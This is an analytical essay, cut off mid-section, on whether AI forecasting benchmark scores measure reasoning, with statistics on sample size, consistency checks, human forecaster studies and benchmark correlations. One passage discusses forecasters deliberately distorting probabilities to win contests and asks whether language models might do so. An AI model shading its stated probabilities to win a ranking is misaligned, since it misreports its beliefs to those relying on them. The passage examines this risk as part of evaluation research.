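1. An agent forecasts from a simulated date, usually midway between the question's opening and its resolution, and can search only articles published before then.
2. It submits a probability, its sources and, in some conditions, a diagram of the events it thinks will lead to the outcome.
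3. A separate system, which knows the outcome, reconstructs the events that led to it and ranks the five most important.
4. The test measures how many of those five key events appear in the agent's diagram, with similar wording and a date within seven days, and what share of the agent's sources also appear in the reconstruction.

Six models answered up to 120 questions each. After removing questions that had opened before a model's knowledge cutoff, 525 forecasts remained in each condition. With both search and a diagram, the agents got 338 right and 187 wrong. The right forecasts included 10.8% of the key events, compared with 8.0% for the wrong ones, and 62.6% of the sources behind them were relevant, compared with 48.0%. When agents could search but didn't draw a diagram, the share of relevant sources was almost the same for right forecasts (63.7%) and wrong ones (61.5%).

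These measures score reasoning on a scale with no line between good and bad, so they can't be used to count how often a right answer came with bad reasoning, or a wrong answer with good reasoning. On average, though, both mismatches appear. Right forecasts named about one key event in nine, hardly more than wrong ones, and nearly half of the sources behind wrong forecasts were relevant. In one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong forecasts had a slightly higher share of relevant sources than right ones (60.0% against 56.4%), though only 21 of its forecasts were wrong. Drawing the diagram also didn't make the agents more accurate. Their accuracy was 64.4% with it and 68.8% with search alone.

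Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of all 120 questions correctly, but only 52.7% of the 55 that opened after its knowledge cutoff. This suggests that it recalled some of the earlier answers instead of forecasting them.

The low event figures don't prove bad reasoning. Some key events may not have happened by the forecast date, although moving the date to one day before resolution raised the share only to 14.4%. Looser matching of the wording raised the original 9.8% average to 14.2%. Human reviewers also found mistakes in the reconstructions, accepting 68% of the 492 events they checked and rejecting 23% as factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event. And "this sort of thing rarely happens" is often an excellent reason for a forecast, but it doesn't involve a specific event. The results are better evidence of a loose connection between accuracy and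 the ability to trace causes than of luck in the correct forecasts.

### Whether the forecasts fit together

A forecaster's answers can be compared with one another before anything has happened. Suppose a system gives a party a 30% chance of winning an election, and in answer to another question gives a 40% chance that it will win and then raise sales tax. The second event can't be likelier than the first, because it includes it. This mistake costs accuracy whatever happens, as replacing both numbers with 35% shows:

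| Outcome | Sum of Brier scores, 30% and 40% | Sum of Brier scores, 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Party wins and raises the tax | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Party wins and doesn't raise it | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Party loses | 0.250 | 0.245 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Daniel Paleka and colleagues, ICLR 2025) tests forecasters on generated sets of logically related questions. It measures each logical inconsistency by how much a trader could earn by betting against the forecaster's probabilities. Paleka and colleagues reported that these consistency scores correlated with the Brier scores the same forecasters later received.

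That correlation is useful for anyone who can't wait for outcomes, but it doesn't make consistency a measure of judgment, because stronger models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. A system that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and on "and" and "or" questions without using any information about the world. After training, OpenForecaster's forecasts became more accurate but contradicted each other more often on opposites. A developer could also use a program to make the numbers consistent afterwards, as with the 35% above, without improving the model's understanding of the election. Good judgment requires consistency, so a large violation is good evidence of a fault, but passing the checks is much weaker evidence of good judgment.

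### How many questions it takes to rule out luck

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes the luck of getting easy or hard ones, but not the luck of the outcomes. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, which is 50% on every question, and a rival always says 60%. The rival's Brier score is better by 0.09 when the event happens (0.16 against 0.25) and worse by 0.11 when it doesn't (0.36 against 0.25). On average the rival is worse by 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

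Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√n. A gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when n is 400. It therefore takes about 400 questions to detect an error of ten percentage points on every question, which is a serious fault in a forecaster. Detecting an error of five points takes 1,600, because the gap shrinks to a quarter while the standard deviation only halves.

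Even 400 questions would be enough to detect the gap only about half the time, because chance can make the observed gap smaller than the true one. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 785 questions. Actual forecasts can also vary more than in this example. The intervals that Turtel and colleagues give for their trained and untrained models imply a standard deviation of about 0.15, which raises the figure of 400 to about 900. The superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench is based on 57 resolved questions, so a gap would have to reach about 0.026 to be significant, even if both sides had answered the same questions and the standard deviation were only 0.1.

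All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about whether different share prices will be higher next month all depend partly on whether the stock market rises. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions give only as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 400 questions in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 83 independent questions, and a gap of 0.01 is smaller than one standard error.

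Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing varied subjects. The American tournaments covered subjects from bond yields to Arctic sea ice, and Satopää and colleagues found that forecasts on one event had an average correlation of only 0.12 with forecasts on another. Benchmarks that draw on a few sources are less varied. Paleka and colleagues cite a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from the ACLED conflict database and 509 from Yahoo Finance.

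### Bold bets on one common cause

When questions share a cause, a forecaster can also win a contest by gambling. Paleka and colleagues show this with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every question in the contest has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes, and if tails, one third. Nobody sees the coin, so the honest forecast for every question is 50%. The table converts their example to Brier scores, where lower is better.

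| Forecaster | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 67% | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Always says 33% | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Always says 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but, with enough questions, finishes second whichever way the coin lands. Adding questions makes this more certain, because the same coin decides them all. Something similar could happen on a test that asks for forecasts of 2025 American policy as of September 2024. A system that treats one result of the presidential election as certain has about an even chance of an outstanding score, while a system that allows for both results has almost none.

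Forecasters sometimes shade their answers deliberately. The winner of a contest about 2022 said he had chosen his answers to give himself the best chance of winning, which isn't the same as making each answer as accurate as possible. Satopää and colleagues suspect that superforecasters did something similar when they cut their forecasts for some unlikely events to zero in the last ten days before the outcome, even though there was still time for surprises. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will score slightly better nearly every time and occasionally much worse.

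It is unclear whether language models make bets like these. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models are consistent enough across questions to sustain one. But the same problem can arise unintentionally. If developers enter dozens of systems with different leanings, the one that happened to lean the right way will rank first, and its score will overstate its skill. Consistency checks won't catch this, because a forecaster who is certain of an election result can still give coherent probabilities. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that no single event decides every result. ForecastBench partly does this by releasing new question sets every two weeks.

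### Can analysis replace judgment?

The previous arguments assume that a good forecaster needs judgment. De Neufville questions this in Telling the Future because he thinks explicit base rates can replace most of it. He accepts that language models generally have worse judgment than people, because they lack the unspoken knowledge of how things tend to go that people get from experience. But an AI agent can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and if it can estimate nearly every part of a forecast from past cases, it doesn't need the hunches a person would use.

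The BIN results partly support him. If superforecasters succeeded more by being consistent than by being insightful, AI systems need less insight to match them than the popular picture of a superforecaster suggests. The results also suggest why AI systems can do so well with averaging and careful arithmetic.

But analysis doesn't remove the need to weigh evidence. In the earlier bills example, an agent that has looked up every rate still has to decide whether the two advantages are separate or the same one counted twice. It could calculate the answer from thousands of similar bills, but with only three it has to judge. De Neufville himself says that agents sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections that other forecasters would make. He points out that people have these faults too, and he expects the problems to be solved. Still, these are faults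 in weighing evidence, and agents that have them are already close to the best human forecasters. It seems likely that the agents make up for weaker judgment by considering more information.

Equal forecasting scores can come from unequal judgment. This is a serious problem for the claim that the scores measure general reasoning, if "general reasoning" means weighing evidence under uncertainty. The claim still holds under Metaculus' broader meaning, which includes finding information and modelling the world. Working through every relevant precedent can fairly be called reasoning, and the human hunch a shortcut. But an ability that consists mostly of exhaustive analysis depends on having material to analyse, such as the election results, time series and past cases that are plentiful for most scored questions. Hatch's objection that machines look backwards is strongest where such records are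 lacking. High scores on well-documented questions don't show whether an agent still reasons well without those records, or whether a person's experience of life would do any better.

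## Correlation with other tests, in people and in AI models

Breaking down a forecasting score shows what contributes to it, but Campbell and Fiske's procedure also requires comparing the score with other tests to see whether it correlates most strongly with tests of reasoning. Researchers have made this comparison carefully in people. There is much less evidence for AI models, and the largest studies don't include forecasting.

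### Which people forecast well

The best human data come from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that discovered the superforecasters. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 volunteers who forecast up to 199 world events over two years, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012. The volunteers first took about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests. The researchers standardised the Brier scores within each question, so that nobody gained by picking easy ones. The table shows how strongly each trait, condition or habit correlated with accuracy, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

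| Trait, condition or habit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (completing visual patterns) | 0.23 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test (resisting an obvious wrong answer) | 0.15 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Political knowledge, two tests | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
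| Number of forecasts made per question | 0.49 |

Raven's matrices are a standard test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Scores on them had a correlation of 0.23 with forecasting accuracy, which accounts for about 5% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters. Ability, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a multiple correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about 10%.

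Knowledge predicted forecasting accuracy as well as reasoning did when Mellers and colleagues combined the ability tests into one intelligence score and the two knowledge tests into another. Each score correlated with accuracy at 0.22. Raven's matrices hardly correlated with the knowledge tests (0.05 and 0.08), so reasoning and knowledge contributed largely separately to accuracy. These results are therefore weak evidence that forecasting accuracy measures reasoning specifically. The article's text also gives a correlation of 0.59 between knowledge and accuracy, but in its correlation table 0.59 is the correlation between the two knowledge tests.

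The number of forecasts a person makes per question is the strongest correlate of accuracy, but it partly reflects how much information they had. Someone who revises a forecast in the final week has seen more news than someone who answered once, earlier. When Mellers and colleagues refitted their model using only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared and the other relationships stayed strong.

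The correlations with ability are probably higher in the general population. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree and did about as well as MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test. A correlation shrinks when the people in a sample have similar scores. If scores on Raven's matrices were spread 1.5 times as widely in the general population, the usual correction for this would raise the correlation from 0.23 to about 0.33.

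The correlation between Raven's matrices scores and forecasting accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Two years of practice seems to have made up for some differences in raw ability, although the questions also changed over that time.

Forecasting itself looked like a single skill. Scores on different questions were consistent (a reliability of 0.88, where 1 would mean no noise), and people who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in data from two seasons of another tournament.

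Later work suggests that part of the skill is specific to forecasting. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating probabilities on new evidence predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. One task checks whether people treat 9 in 100 as more likely than 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1.

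The 75% figure should be interpreted cautiously because the test includes real forecasting questions, and past forecasting accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy. De Neufville's newsletter summary of the research gives more than 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the cognitive tasks alone. The two accounts may describe different versions of the analysis. Even 40% is about four times the share that Mellers and colleagues got from ability, knowledge and open-mindedness. This is probably because extending a pattern and updating a probability are much more like forecasting than completing a visual puzzle is.

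De Neufville also notes that the test identifies the worst forecasters better than the best ones. That limits its use for comparing AI systems with people, because the best systems now score close to superforecasters.

### Why models may not follow the human pattern

The people in these tournaments read much the same news and differed mainly in ability, knowledge and effort. AI models differ in size, training data and what their developers chose to train them for. A developer can improve one skill without improving others, as happened with OpenForecaster, a small model that overtook a much larger one on its developers' own forecasting questions. A correlation that holds among people, who mostly learn their skills together, need not hold among models trained this way.

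The habits in the table also mean something different in a model. A person who revises a forecast often is probably diligent or interested, but a scaffold revises every hour if its developer sets a timer. The strongest correlate of accuracy in people, how often they revise, is therefore a program setting in a scaffold. Likewise, political knowledge would differ far less among current models than it did among the volunteers, since all the models have read an enormous amount about politics, though they lack last week's news.

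Whether forecasting goes with reasoning in models is therefore something to measure directly, across many models.

### The correlations ForecastBench found in 2024

In an early study, the paper that introduced ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues tested 17 language models. Forecasting accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It also rose with the logarithm of the computing power used to train the model. The correlation between the Brier score and that logarithm was −0.67 (p = 0.046), which is negative because lower Brier scores are better.

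A correlation of that size with that p-value implies a sample of only about nine models, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation's strength runs from almost 0 to about 0.92. Karger and colleagues also used the relationship to predict how much computing power a model would need to match superforecasters, and the upper end of their interval was about 900 times the lower end.

Neither comparison involves a reasoning test. Computing power is an input to training, and people vote on the Arena for many reasons, including style. The benchmark's design may also have contributed to the correlations. When a prompt included the crowd's forecast, a model could score well on unresolved market questions by staying near it. That rewards following a prompt reliably, which also wins votes on the Arena.

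The models of 2024 have since been replaced, so a newer figure would be more useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation, republishes ForecastBench scores on its benchmarking hub. It also maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model and which Epoch AI compares to an IQ test. Epoch AI does not report a correlation between the two in its descriptions of them. Anyone calculating one would first need to check whether the index includes ForecastBench, because including a test in an index creates some correlation between them.

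Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of other benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, and with five models only perfect agreement on the ranking is statistically significant, so the median over many pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair. Benchmarks with very different content evidently rank models in similar ways, so forecasting could correlate at about 0.7 with a reasoning test without any special connection to reasoning.

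### The general factor

More than a century ago, the psychologist Charles Spearman named the general factor in people's test scores *g*. The statistics behind it are simple when every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. With k tests, the largest single dimension then accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance. For twelve tests that correlate at 0.79, this is (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%.

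*One Capability or Many?*, a study by Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford, found an average correlation of 0.79 between its twelve benchmarks. The largest dimension accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, but that high percentage mostly follows from the strong correlations and doesn't explain them.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies the same idea to 39 models and 14 benchmarks. He points out that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. By that definition, a new generation of models could be far more capable than the last and still have a weaker general factor, if each developer's models excelled at different things.

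Researchers don't agree on how many factors explain AI models' benchmark scores. Zhu lists studies that found one factor among 591 models, three among 29 and eight among 60. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second of borderline significance, which its author described as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to the changing set of models and to benchmark collections too narrow to cover the full range of cognitive tasks. Narrow collections matter here because a general factor extracted without any forecasting benchmark doesn't show how forecasting relates to it.

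### Removing the effect of release date

Suppose a school tests pupils aged six to sixteen on spelling and the long jump. The older pupils do better at both, so the two scores correlate strongly, although spelling doesn't help anyone jump. Among pupils of the same age the correlation may disappear.

Release dates cause a similar problem for AI models. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks rank models released years apart in the same order. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete and cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

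A partial correlation removes the shared effect of date. The analyst predicts each test score from the release date, takes what is left over in each, and correlates the leftovers. For forecasting (F), another test (T) and date (D), the result is:

r(F, T without D) = (r_FT − r_FD × r_TD) / √((1 − r_FD²)(1 − r_TD²))

If all three pairs correlate at 0.8, this gives (0.8 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.44. The share of variance between models that the relationship explains falls from 64% to 20%. The result depends heavily on how strongly the scores correlate with date, as the next table shows for the same raw correlation of 0.8.

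| Correlation of both tests with release date | Forecasting and the other test, date removed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 |

A partial correlation of 0.44 would need about 21 models to reach statistical significance, more than twice as many as the 2024 result on computing power was based on.

Adjusting for release date also removes real progress because, as Zhu points out, later models come with newer data, algorithms and training methods. If models forecast better in 2026 than in 2024 because they reason better, the adjustment discards the effect that proponents of forecasting have in mind. The adjusted correlation answers the narrower question of whether the better reasoners among models of the same age are also the better forecasters, which is more useful to someone choosing between current models. It is also a stricter test of the claim that forecasting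 measures reasoning, because better search and calibration could also raise forecasting scores over time.

### Noise hides part of the relationship

Random error in either test lowers the correlation between their scores, so the underlying abilities may be more strongly correlated than the scores are. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If a forecasting test and a reasoning test correlate at 0.5 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the estimated correlation between the underlying abilities is 0.5/√(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.68.

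In the human data, the reliability was 0.88 for forecasting and 0.71 for Raven's matrices. Correcting for this measurement error raises the correlation between them from 0.23 to 0.29. Fluid intelligence still accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in forecasting accuracy in that sample, so noisy tests are not the main reason the relationship is weak.

The correction can mislead when a test is very unreliable. The numeracy test in the Mellers study had three questions that most volunteers found very easy, and its reliability was only 0.11. The correction raises its correlation from 0.09 to 0.29, the same as for Raven's matrices. Numeracy could matter as much as fluid intelligence, but three easy questions can't show that, and the correction also triples the uncertainty in the correlation.

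AI forecasting scores are probably less reliable than the volunteers' scores. Reliability falls when there are fewer questions. By the standard formula, a tournament a quarter as long would have had a reliability of about 0.65 instead of 0.88. Reliability also falls when the forecasters are more alike. Suppose the true Brier scores of models from the past three years have a standard deviation of 0.03, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The reliability is then 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0004), or 0.69. Among models released in one season, true scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.01, and the same test would have a reliability of 0.20.

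The simplest remedy for the date problem, which Zhu recommends, is to compare models released at about the same time. But those models are so alike that a forecasting test has trouble ranking them. An analyst who finds no correlation within one season can't easily tell whether there is none or whether the test was too noisy to show it.

The next table combines the two corrections, with a reliability of 0.6 for forecasting, 0.9 for the other test, and no error in release dates.

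| Correlation | As observed | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and the other test | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Forecasting and release date | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| The other test and release date | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Forecasting and the other test, date removed | 0.29 | 0.46 |

An analyst who starts with a raw correlation of 0.50 could report 0.29, 0.46 or 0.68, depending on which corrections they make. A raw correlation between a forecasting benchmark and a capability index could therefore be too high or too low, and determining which requires the tests' reliabilities and the models' release dates.

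### Two large studies without a forecasting test

Zhu's study is the most careful attempt so far to separate general capability from release date. It uses a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

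Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the variance in models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so it does not rule out no drop. With one row per model, the estimated drop was 24.1 points.

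The study then tested whether four benchmarks of economically useful work, such as GDPval, measure something the other benchmarks don't. A structural test found no separate factor, since only the general factor was larger than random data would produce. A predictive test predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The models' release timing and scale alone explained 46%.

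The structural test found one capability, but the predictive test found that a single number leaves out information useful for prediction. According to Zhu, the results conflict because, with 96 models, a new factor has to be large to stand out from random data, whereas a small gain in prediction can be statistically clear. Using more than one number improved prediction with linear methods, which fitted best, but worsened it with methods based on decision trees.

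The twelve benchmarks cover scientific knowledge, physics, coding, long documents, following instructions and multi-step office work. None involves forecasting, so the study can't show whether forecasting belongs to the general factor, but its method would suit that question well.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) controlled for model size instead of release date. Across 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard test collection, including logical deduction, tracking shuffled objects and recommending films, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when he controlled for each model's number of parameters, so size explains some, but not most, of the agreement between tasks.

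A standard analysis of the same data gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and Kearns argues that this factor largely stands for model size. His own model adds size as a cause of capability and rescales the scores to allow for their flattening near the limits. The dominant factor then split into two, with 41% and 36%. But a version with the rescaling and without size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the rescaling seems to have caused most of the change. When Zhu applied a similar rescaling to the Artificial Analysis scores, the first factor's share instead rose to 91.8%. The size of a general factor evidently depends a good deal on the models, the tests and the analyst's choices.

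Kearns's tasks include no forecasting either, so neither study settles whether forecasting scores belong with tests of reasoning. The data to find out may already exist, because many models on ForecastBench also have scores on other benchmarks. An analyst would have to keep one entry per model, use the runs without a market price in the prompt, adjust for release date, and check whether forecasting scores correlate more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on tests of factual recall. Zhu's predictive test would then show how much of the forecasting score can be predicted from the other benchmarks.

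### When a high correlation is awkward

If such a study found a correlation of 0.95 between forecasting and a capability index, proponents could say that forecasting is a valid measure of general capability. But it would also be nearly redundant, because anyone with access to the index could closely predict the forecasting scores without writing new questions every two weeks and waiting months for the answers.

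A test is worth adding if it predicts something that existing tests miss. Suppose models' ability to weigh evidence in difficult medical cases correlates at 0.6 with both the capability index and forecasting accuracy. The index alone then explains 36% of the variance in that ability across models. How much forecasting adds depends on how strongly it correlates with the index.

| Correlation between forecasting and the index | Differences explained by both together |
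|---|---|
| 0.50 | 48% |
| 0.80 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 37% |

If the forecasting benchmark's correlation with the index is 0.95, it adds one percentage point. At 0.50 it adds twelve, but a correlation that low means forecasting measures something the index largely does not, and the researchers would have to show that this is reasoning and not, for example, better access to news. Forecasting scores need to agree with other reasoning tests to support the claim that forecasting measures reasoning, but they also need to differ in a useful way to justify a separate benchmark.

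People who are sensitive to base rates and update well forecast better than their general intelligence predicts, so a forecasting test gives an employer information that an intelligence test would miss. The studies described here report no comparable result for AI models.

Even if a forecasting benchmark is redundant with other tests, it could help check whether models have memorised them. If forecasting accuracy normally tracks the capability index, a model that does much better on older tests than on forecasting may have seen the older tests' questions in training. It may also be a poor forecaster or lack a search tool, so the gap would only be a reason to investigate. Such gaps may also be too small to change a ranking. Zhu reports that removing benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed how a price index for AI services ranked models (rank correlation 0.998).

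## Scaling: when more capable models forecast better, and when worse

Newer models generally forecast better than older ones, as the 2024 correlation between forecasting accuracy and training compute suggested they would. This is expected if forecasting accuracy measures reasoning, because newer models also reason better. In 2026, however, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found a type of question on which more capable models forecast worse.

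### How fast the scores are improving

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131 on ForecastBench. GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, has a better score of 0.101. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. They also estimated the rate of improvement for each type of question and projected when models would match superforecasters.

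| Questions | Improvement per year | Projected parity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.016 | November 2026 |
| Dataset | 0.020 | June 2026 |
| Market, with the price in the prompt | 0.015 | March 2026 |
| Market, without the price | 0.036 | None given |

On market questions, models improved more than twice as fast when they weren't given the price. A model that can copy the price starts out close to the market's accuracy and has little room to improve. The rate of improvement therefore depends on the design of the test as well as on the models.

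AI systems matched superforecasters at roughly the projected time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they did so on dataset questions in May 2026 and had probably done so overall by July. But the projections came from models that answered a simple prompt without news, while the leading system in July was a scaffold with search and several models. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the trend line was right. The institute's July post gives no new yearly rate.

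Metaculus tracks progress on FutureEval by plotting models' scores against their release dates and fitting a line to those that advance the frontier. The line rises by about 0.9 points a month. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives approximate reference points for the scale: −20 for always answering 50%, 0 for GPT-4 and the average person, 35 for professional forecasters (Pros) and 100 for perfect foresight. In July 2026, Alexander used the line to estimate that the best scaffolded systems were at about 31 and the Pros at 36, so the systems would catch up in about six months. A team of bots had already nearly tied with a team of Pros in the spring tournament.

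The tournaments show a much less regular trend. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' results, the bot team scored −11.3 against the Pros in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and −20.03 in the next three quarters. The gap therefore widened during a year of rapid progress in AI, before nearly closing. Metaculus notes that, given the uncertainty, the bots' true score could have been about −15 in all four of those quarters.

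Release order is also a weak guide to forecasting accuracy among models from the same period. In spring 2026 Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, all using the same prompt. GPT-5.2 scored 8.62, compared with 11.32 for its predecessor, GPT-5.1, and 8.46 for o3, which was released in April 2025. The confidence intervals overlap, so the test can't reliably rank these models.

### What a rising score shows

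Forecasting scores have risen as models have improved at other tasks. This is some evidence that the scores measure reasoning, which would have been hard to argue if they had stayed flat. But the evidence is fairly weak, because models have also become better at recalling facts, following prompts and reading long documents, all of which can raise a forecasting score. A stronger test would have models make forecasts about a world that they have never read about and can't look up.

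*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, collect taxes and fight wars. The computer plays every side. At turn 60 the developers pause the game and produce a report with six maps and about 300 lines of tables and events. Models use the report to answer questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game then continues, and a program scores the answers. All models get the same information, and none can search for news.

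Across 30 models, scores on the game's 4,655 yes/no questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Across 31 models, the game scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is useful convergent evidence, because models that forecast riots and bond yields well also tend to do well in the game's invented world.

The game is weaker as discriminant evidence. Lee and colleagues also asked questions whose answers were already in the report, to check that the models had read it properly. Scores on these questions correlated with the Epoch index at 0.55, slightly more strongly than forecasting scores did. The game therefore provides no evidence that capability correlates more strongly with forecasting than with careful reading.

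The forecasts were also not very good. For the nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, the average Brier score was 0.205 for turn 90, 0.287 for turn 210 and 0.264 for turn 270. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than these models did on turns 210 and 270. Misreading the report doesn't explain this, because the models answered the reading questions almost perfectly. However, all the questions come from only 11 games, and a single war can decide many of them at once.

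The correlation with ForecastBench also varies with the horizon. It was 0.63 for turn 90, 0.17 for turn 210 and 0.48 for turn 270. Ten people who tried 24 of the questions about quantities did no better than someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers, but the group was too small to show how well people could do.

### Forecasting a quantity

Besides yes/no questions, the game includes questions about quantities, such as the number of cities the Komi will have at turn 240. Models answer these with five quantiles: p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90. The p90 is the number that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The p50 is the number it thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below.

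To score such a forecast, researchers use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and let y be the actual outcome. Then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The term 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise. For each threshold z, the squared difference is the Brier score of the yes/no question "will the outcome be z or less?" The integral adds these Brier scores over all thresholds. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast.

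Suppose two forecasters each give an 80% chance that a state will report exactly 100 measles cases in a given week and a 20% chance of an outbreak. They disagree only about how large the outbreak would be. The state then reports 100 cases.

| Forecast | Brier score for "more than 500 cases?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 1,100 cases | 0.04 | 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 |
| 20% chance of 10,100 cases | 0.04 | 0.04 × 10,000 = 400 |

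Both forecasters get the same score on the yes/no question because both gave a 20% chance of more than 500 cases. The second forecaster's CRPS is ten times worse because that forecaster was wrong about many more thresholds.

### Where more capable models did worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested 29 models, ranging in capability from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities like these. The table shows rank correlations between the models' capability, measured by the Epoch index, and their accuracy, measured by CRPS. A negative number means more capable models tended to be less accurate.

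| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Steady growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
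| Modern US flu | +0.14 (not significant) |

In the game, the reversal came from quantities that can collapse, such as a civilisation's treasury, which fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases. Correlations were negative for all four such quantities and positive for the other two. One of those two, the number of technologies, can't fall. Merrill and colleagues put the odds of that exact split at 1 in 64, but they acknowledge in an appendix that the true odds are less impressive because all six correlations come from the same games. The 95% interval for the overall result, from −0.72 to −0.02, barely excludes zero.

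To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Cases grow exponentially until a public health measure cuts transmission, then peak and decline. The AI models saw the first 60 days as an unlabeled list of numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. For comparison, the researchers also generated series that grew in a straight line and then dropped suddenly. More capable models forecast these better, whether the drop was temporary or permanent. One appendix describes the correlation for the temporary drop as null instead of positive, but neither version shows a reversal. The reversal therefore seems to require accelerating growth that later breaks, not just a sudden drop.

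Measles is the best real-world test, because Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid, housing and hyperinflation data knowing that growth had ended, so anyone who extrapolated growth was bound to do badly. For measles they used all 1,339 state seasons from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records, including mild seasons. More capable models did better at two weeks, but their advantage was gone by eight weeks, and by sixteen they did worse.

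On flu, more capable models were not clearly better or worse forecasters. Merrill and colleagues expected this, because flu seasons rise less explosively than measles outbreaks. The modern data support that explanation, but the historical flu comparison used only seven models, so it could have detected only a very strong relationship.

### Model size and post-training

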